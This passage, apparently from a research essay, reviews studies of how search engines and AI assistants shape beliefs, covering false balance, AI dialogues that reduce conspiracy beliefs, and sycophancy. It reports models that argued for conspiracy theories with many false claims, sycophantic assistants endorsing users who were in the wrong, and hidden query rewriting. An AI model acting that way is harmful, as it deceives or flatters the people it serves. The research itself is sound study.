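The false trust rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so someone who accepts 40 answers, 10 of them wrong, has a rate of 25%. Explanations that gave both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer produced the lowest rate, while explanations that only supported the answer produced a very high one. Two-sided explanations can therefore help people catch mistakes. But the rate does not count correct answers that people reject, and a list of weaknesses could easily lead people to reject more of them.

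### Topics people care about

Broadening worked in Leung and Urminsky's studies, but mostly for people who weren't trying to support a belief. Only 5% to 7% of participants asked about age and thinking said they had written their query for that purpose, and excluding them did not change the results. This fits the habit explanation. Urminsky acknowledged in the interview that people asked about hot-button political issues would report quite different goals.

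Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, chose harder topics. They gave 255 people search results on whether abortion should be legal or whether obesity is a disease. Some saw results that alternated between the two sides, and others saw six results from one side first. The ranking had no direct effect on how far attitudes moved. That depended on how strong the attitude had been and how much the person favoured agreeable results when clicking, as the motivational account predicts. But people were preparing for a mock debate, the situation in which Canon's participants looked for opposing material, so they may have worked around the slanted rankings to collect arguments from both sides.

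Other recent experiments with chat also found little change in attitudes. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), 66% of chatbot users and 68% of search engine users had the same attitude after a session on a debated topic as before it. Both groups learned between two and three new arguments. People can evidently learn what the other side thinks without changing their minds, which may be a good outcome on a debated topic.

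*DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 Americans' conversations with a language model to earlier deliberative polls, in which groups of citizens study a policy and discuss it before giving their opinions. Across 65 policy questions, the polls narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points (p = 0.02), while the conversations didn't significantly change it (a rise of 0.03, p = 0.71). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it didn't test an assistant designed for balance. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that talking with a capable, well-informed model is enough to bring opposing camps together. Participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them, and perhaps this narrows the gap in a way that a summary of those people's arguments can't.

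None of these experiments tested a patient who has paid for her treatment and privately doubts it. Caffeine drinkers have too little at stake, and views on abortion involve values that no trial could settle. Whether traction works is a factual question, but one that some people badly want answered a particular way.

### When "pros and cons" misleads

Traction also shows how a balanced answer can mislead. An assistant with Leung and Urminsky's broad instruction might write: "Supporters say traction relieves pressure on the discs, and many patients report improvement. Critics point to trials that found no benefit. Results vary from person to person." Each sentence is defensible, but a reader would conclude that the experts are split, when the trials in the Cochrane review mostly agree.

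This is the false-balance objection, and a little arithmetic shows why it is serious. Evidence should change a person's odds according to

ln(odds afterwards) = ln(odds before) + w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …

Each w is the weight of one piece of evidence, positive if it favours traction and negative if it counts against it. If a reader sees an equal number of pros and cons and takes them all to be equally strong, they cancel out, whatever the evidence is. If she was 80% sure that traction works, she will still be 80% sure.

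The following weights are more realistic, but they are invented for this example. Patients would praise traction almost as often if it did nothing, because backs tend to recover anyway, so three testimonials might get a weight of 0.1 each. The review might get −2, which means its findings are about seven times as likely if traction doesn't work as if it does. The total is −1.7, which lowers odds of 4 to 1 in favour to about 0.73 to 1. The reader goes from 80% sure that traction works to 42%.

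Balanced material seems to draw real readers towards the middle. In Leung and Urminsky's first Google experiment on caffeine, people who searched for benefits rated it 5.06, people who searched for risks rated it 3.51, and people who used a two-sided term rated it 4.43, a little above halfway between the other two groups. A middle view may be about right for caffeine, but it is a mistake for a treatment that doesn't work, such as traction. In White and Horvitz's study, people who doubted that a treatment worked moved sharply towards "yes" after seeing balanced results, which would have made them less accurate about traction.

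*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a chatbot built by Shreya Dubey and colleagues that offered eight headlines on climate change: four from mainstream science and four from its opponents, including some who call climate change a hoax. In a study of 177 people, those who believed in conspiracy theories trusted the chatbot more than others did. They read roughly as many mainstream summaries as everyone else but spent less time on them than on the opponents' summaries. A second study, of 58 people, also found greater trust among those who believed in climate conspiracies.

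Equal treatment succeeded in making the chatbot welcome to people who distrust the news, but Dubey acknowledges that putting fringe claims beside established science could legitimise misinformation. Her team had no version of the chatbot that weighted the evidence, so the studies don't show how much of these people's trust an honest account of the science would have lost.

Language models don't necessarily produce false balance by default. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on questions where scientists agree, with users who expressed doubt, and found that the models didn't respond by treating the two positions as comparable. An instruction to give pros and cons on every topic could therefore introduce false balance.

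The value of broader answers also depends on the quality of the other information available. Urminsky gave the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. A broader search could bring up conspiracy sites and leave people worse informed than a narrow one would. For traction, a broader search might add a clinic's testimonials.

An assistant could instead search both sides and give stronger findings more space. For the search, it could follow an instruction from Xiao and Yu's study of search agents, to open at least one source per candidate answer. It might then write: "Probably not. A review of 32 trials found little or no effect on pain or return to work. Most of the trials had weaknesses, so a larger one could change this. Many people do improve after traction, but backs often recover without it." This answer includes the same favourable fact as the pros-and-cons version, but also explains why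 that fact is weak evidence.

White proposes that search engines display base rates, which would supply part of that reason. A base rate is how common something is in general, such as the share of people with back pain who recover within a few months whatever they do. A patient who has met several satisfied customers also needs the recovery rate for untreated people, but she is unlikely to search for it. Base rates would also help people who search for chest pain. But good figures don't always exist, and a figure for the wrong group can mislead, as when someone whose back has hurt for three years sees the recovery rate for a fresh strain.

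An assistant that weights evidence has to decide how strong each piece is. If it gets this wrong, it will mislead people more than a list would, because a list leaves the judgement to the reader. On questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, there is no weight of evidence to report, and the right answer is a fair account of each side. The assistant therefore has to recognise which kind of question it has been asked, and many questions involve both evidence and values.

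None of the experiments here compared a balanced answer with an evidence-weighted one. A test could give people who believe in a treatment such as traction, and people who doubt it, one of three answers of equal length: one that addresses only their question, one that lists pros and cons, and one weighted by the evidence. It should cover several treatments, half of which work, so that making everyone more sceptical would not improve accuracy overall. The outcome would be how many people judge each treatment correctly, immediately afterwards and a month later. Usefulness ratings would matter more than they did for caffeine, because an evidence-weighted answer would imply to the patient halfway through her six sessions that she was wrong to book them.

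## Assistants that argue the other side, and whether users keep them

An assistant that weighs the evidence will sometimes have to tell the patient that she is wrong. Experiments on conspiracy theories, which psychologists often treat as the hardest beliefs to change, suggest that people are more receptive to unwelcome evidence from an AI than research on motivated reasoning would predict.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each description in one sentence, and people rated how sure they were that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed only those who answered 50 or more. They randomly assigned 60% of people to three rounds of conversation with the model, after giving it each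 person's reasons and instructing it to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The rest talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted about eight minutes on average.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who didn't, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Both differences are roughly a fifth of people's original belief. Most people who discussed their theory in the first experiment still didn't lean against it afterward, though 27% ended up below 50, compared with 2% of the others.

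Costello and colleagues also report these differences as 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, which are very large for this kind of research. They are this large partly because the study left out everyone whose starting rating was below 50. That limited starting ratings to half of the scale, and the same difference in points equals more standard deviations when scores are close together. The differences in points are therefore a better guide to the size of the effect.

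The change also lasted. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, average belief hadn't detectably risen. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the difference would still have been 12.7 points. People who lowered their ratings only to be polite would have had little reason to do so again two months later.

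But the original paper contained errors. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which says the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding mistake added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 people, and the reduction was still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original paper and may change slightly. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments.

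### Which part of the conversation changed minds

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Their first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 believers, and their second used the newer GPT-5.2 with 903.

| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | First | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | First | 11.6 |
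| Answers about half as long | First | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | First | 11.9 |
| People told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | First | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | First | 3.8 |
| Standard | Second | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | Second | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | Second | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the model still told people that their theory was false, but it relied more on stories and on asking them to think about the harm conspiracy beliefs do to others. The other versions in the first experiment didn't differ detectably from the standard one. But each comparison could reliably detect only losses of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so a debate format or an advance warning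 might still weaken the effect by a smaller amount.

These results suggest that a short reply to the back-pain patient's own reasons would work better than a general lecture. If she believes in traction because her cousin improved after it, the assistant can explain how often backs recover without it. It is partly a guess that tailoring the reply helps, though, because all the factual versions were tailored to the person's theory, and nobody compared them with an equally good set of facts written for everyone.

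Related studies found similar effects with other groups. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested 1,224 Americans who held such beliefs. Talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced the beliefs and improved attitudes to Jews among people who had initially viewed them unfavourably. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people on whether it matters who people think they are talking to. According to Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, people's beliefs changed whether they thought they were talking to a machine or a person, so they don't seem to be deferring to a machine because they think it is impartial.

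Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried to improve the method by appealing to people's values. They gave 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election a fact-check tailored either to their claim alone or to both their claim and their values. Both worked, but the appeal to values added no detectable benefit.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people shut out evidence against beliefs they need. A weaker version of the motivational account is still plausible, because people changed their minds less when the theory mattered more to them. In the 2024 paper, the effect was only 5.8 points among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. In the second 2026 experiment, it was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory as very important and 14.7 among the rest, though this trend could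 be due to chance (p = 0.11). Importance is also an imperfect measure of motive, since someone who has cared about a theory for years has had time to collect reasons for it.

People's existing views also affect how much they believe the assistant. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to check claims about climate change. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus rated its answers as more credible. This looks like biased assimilation, and it means an accurate answer will seem least credible to the people who most need it. They may still learn from it, as Guess and Coppock's participants learned from studies they rated as poor.

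### Learning political facts

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a set of trials led by the UK AI Security Institute, is closer to ordinary use, since most people who ask an assistant a question aren't looking for a rebuttal. The researchers first surveyed 2,499 voters after the July 2024 UK election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used one to look up political information before the vote.

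In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. Researching a topic raised belief in true statements relative to false ones by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. Using the chatbot instead of the search engine added a further 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

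The researchers conclude that the two tools work equally well, but their data don't rule out a meaningful difference. They had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and the interval extends beyond that range in both directions. The chatbot could have been a third less effective than search or 50% more effective.

These numbers also average over people with opposing prior views, and people who began with a false belief may have learned less than those who began with none. A second trial, with 1,711 people, offers indirect evidence about prior views. The researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing view or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). Sharma and colleagues' agreeable assistant did lead users to ask more one-sided questions,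 but an assistant can endorse someone's opinion on immigration and still give them the right figures.

### Nobody chose the conversation

In all of these experiments, researchers assigned people to conversations, whereas selective exposure concerns what people choose. Costello and colleagues think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. If one believer in ten did, and the conversation lowered their belief by 13 points, average belief among all believers would fall by only 1.3 points.

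The second experiment in *Just the Facts* offers a small hint about what people do when they can leave. Although participants were paid to finish, 5.1% of those assigned to discuss their own theory never gave a final rating, compared with 2.4% of those who discussed an unrelated topic and 0.8% of those who read a single message. The difference between the two conversations could be chance, and both may have lost more people than the message because conversations take longer. But the single message had about 79% of the full effect (with an interval from 58% to 101%), so an assistant that makes its case only once may lose little of the effect.

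### The same skill works for false claims

In the 2024 experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true. But the AI's accuracy doesn't explain why people believed it, because they had no easy way to check its claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory. In the fourth experiment, they also allowed it to invent evidence.

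| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when told to argue against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory that the researchers told it to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. But the other models' results mean that an assistant's success in changing minds is no evidence that it is right. The participants were initially unsure, so the experiments don't show that an AI could strengthen a committed believer's views as easily.

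When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without that instruction. Its arguments against them lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Part of the reduction in the first effect came from conversations in which the model began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

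But an assistant can mislead people with true statements. In the most accurate conversations with the standard model, arguing for a conspiracy still raised belief in it by 11.5 points. A traction clinic's chatbot could do the same by reporting that most of its patients improve and leaving out how many people improve without traction. A rule about accuracy therefore has to cover the overall impression as well as each sentence.

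### Do people go back to an assistant that disagrees?

If the assistant the patient already uses gives her criticism of traction, she doesn't have to look for it herself. But she can stop using the assistant, so it is still a source she chooses.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. In an average of 51% of cases, the models told these people that they weren't at fault.

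In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an assistant that researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. On seven-point scales, users of the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than users of the other version did, and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Another experiment, in which 804 people read a ready-made answer to an imaginary conflict, had similar results.

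The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 people and changes the 50% figure to 49%. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal about the paper, says the findings establish a causal link between how developers align models and how users behave. That overstates the findings, because the experiments varied the assistant's answers, not the training that produces such answers in real products.

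Each person in the live experiment talked to only one assistant, and people who say they would return may not do so. But when 500 people in another experiment tried three assistants and picked one to continue with, the sycophantic one was also the most popular choice. The coaching copilot frustrated many of its users too. However, people rated Leung and Urminsky's broader answers about caffeine as no less useful than narrow ones. People may not mind a wider view of coffee, but they seem to mind hearing that they treated a friend badly. A patient who has paid for six sessions would probably mind an opposing view more than someone asking about coffee, but less than someone told they had treated a friend badly.

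The conspiracy experiments don't settle whether people like an assistant that challenges them. The summary of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* reports that people found the AI more informative and collaborative when it promoted a theory. But in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher when the AI argued against the theory. Either the later experiments reversed the earlier result or one of the two statements is a mistake.

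A small model shows why returning matters. Suppose an assistant corrects c mistaken beliefs a month, and each month a user keeps it with probability q. She will then use it for 1/(1 − q) months on average, and over that time

total corrections = c / (1 − q)

If 90% of users stay each month, the average user stays for ten months. If a blunter assistant keeps only 80%, the average falls to five months, so the assistant has to correct users twice as much per month to have the same total effect. These rates are invented, and no study here followed users for long enough to measure real ones. The calculation also doesn't account for where users go next. If they move to an assistant that agrees with everything, the blunt one may have left them worse off.

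### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Users can also keep an assistant that disagrees with them and still protect their beliefs by choosing which answers to check. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), draws on interviews with people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly. Researchers also watched them use the tools. Interviewees tended to check an answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high. One person in India, for example, compared ChatGPT's answers about gold prices with their own thinking.

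Checking surprising answers is sensible up to a point, because a contradiction means either the user or the assistant has made a mistake. But checking unwelcome answers more often than welcome ones can turn an unbiased assistant into a biased source. Suppose a user gets 50 welcome answers and 50 unwelcome ones, with five errors in each set. She checks 20% of the welcome answers and 80% of the unwelcome ones, and checking always reveals an error. On average, she will miss four errors that suit her and one that doesn't.

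Links don't solve this problem if people don't open them. Many interviewees took the presence of sources as a guarantee of quality. One American said that because "you can always double check if you want to", there was no need to. Among those who did check, the most common method was to compare two chatbots, which is a weak test because both may draw on the same pages. CNTI warns against using this small, varied group of interviewees to estimate how common these habits are.

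The second reason for checking, that a wrong answer could do harm, is more encouraging because an assistant could point out what is at stake. People who checked answers about their legal rights went to government sites and law firms, presumably for this reason. Telling the patient "Before you pay for more sessions, it's worth checking this" would give her a reason to read an answer that agrees with her as carefully as one that doesn't.

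### Building disagreement into an assistant

A broad default reaches people who would never press a "Search Broadly" button. In the Chicago Booth Review interview, Urminsky declined to say how broad the default should be, but argued that companies should make it easy to change because people rarely make extra effort. When asked about traction, the assistant could say by default whether it works and include a link to an explanation of how it is supposed to work.

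An assistant that disagrees about everything will lose users over trivial matters. It makes more sense to disagree when the evidence is firm and a mistake would have serious consequences, and to do it early, before the patient has paid for anything.

A harsh tone doesn't seem to help, since presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference to belief. The assistant could first acknowledge why the cousin's recovery impressed the patient, then give her the trial results.

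Citing sources the user trusts is harder to get right. Metzger and colleagues found that people rate sources that agree with them as more credible, so a patient who doubts Cochrane might accept the same conclusion from a physiotherapists' association. But an assistant that starts by asking what will persuade her could choose weak evidence from popular names. It should first determine what the evidence supports, then look for a trusted source that reports it accurately. It must also check that each cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

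### Steering people who didn't ask for it

The patient asked about traction and didn't ask anyone to improve her beliefs. If an assistant rewrites her question, chooses when to disagree and picks sources she will trust, it is managing her thinking for her own good, which critics can fairly call paternalistic. A company can also influence hundreds of millions of people this way, far more than a friend could, and its view of what is true may serve its own interests or a government's.

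Every answer influences what people believe, as defenders of such designs can point out. An assistant that explains only how traction relieves pain pushes a user towards believing that traction works. But this doesn't justify hiding the influence, since an assistant can influence her just as much openly. Leung and Urminsky changed people's queries without telling them, and Urminsky expects commercial tools to do more of this kind of customising behind the scenes.

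The assistant can answer the objection better by telling her what it's doing, which seems to weaken the effect only a little. In *Just the Facts*, belief still fell substantially when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and also when the AI only tried to inform them. So an assistant doesn't need to hide its aim, or even to try to persuade. It could write, "You asked how traction works. I also looked up whether it does." But a warning isn't quite consent. People in the experiment couldn't switch to a friendlier assistant, and some real users would.

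The user's goals also matter. Urminsky points out in the same interview that researchers can't call an outcome bad if the user wanted it, as when someone searches for material to win an argument with a friend. A frightened patient may likewise prefer not to read about her prognosis today. The assistant can respect both preferences without misleading anyone by telling the debater that it is giving only one side, and by leaving out the patient's prognosis without implying that it is good.

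If assistants are to correct mistakes, someone has to decide what counts as one. *Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes standards of honesty for AI systems, warns against making any one mechanism the arbiter of truth. Politicians could take control of it for propaganda or censorship, or it could entrench current opinions. The paper therefore proposes rules that target egregious falsehoods and leave AI systems free to put forward unconventional views.

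By that standard, an assistant should correct a clinic's claim that traction cures nine patients in ten, but it shouldn't order the patient to cancel her sessions. The Cochrane reviewers rated much of their evidence as low quality, and she may have her own reasons to continue. The assistant can tell her what the trials found and how sure the reviewers were, and leave the decision to her. The objection is much stronger on abortion, where the disagreement is mostly about values. An assistant that tried to change people's minds about abortion would be campaigning, even if all its facts were true.
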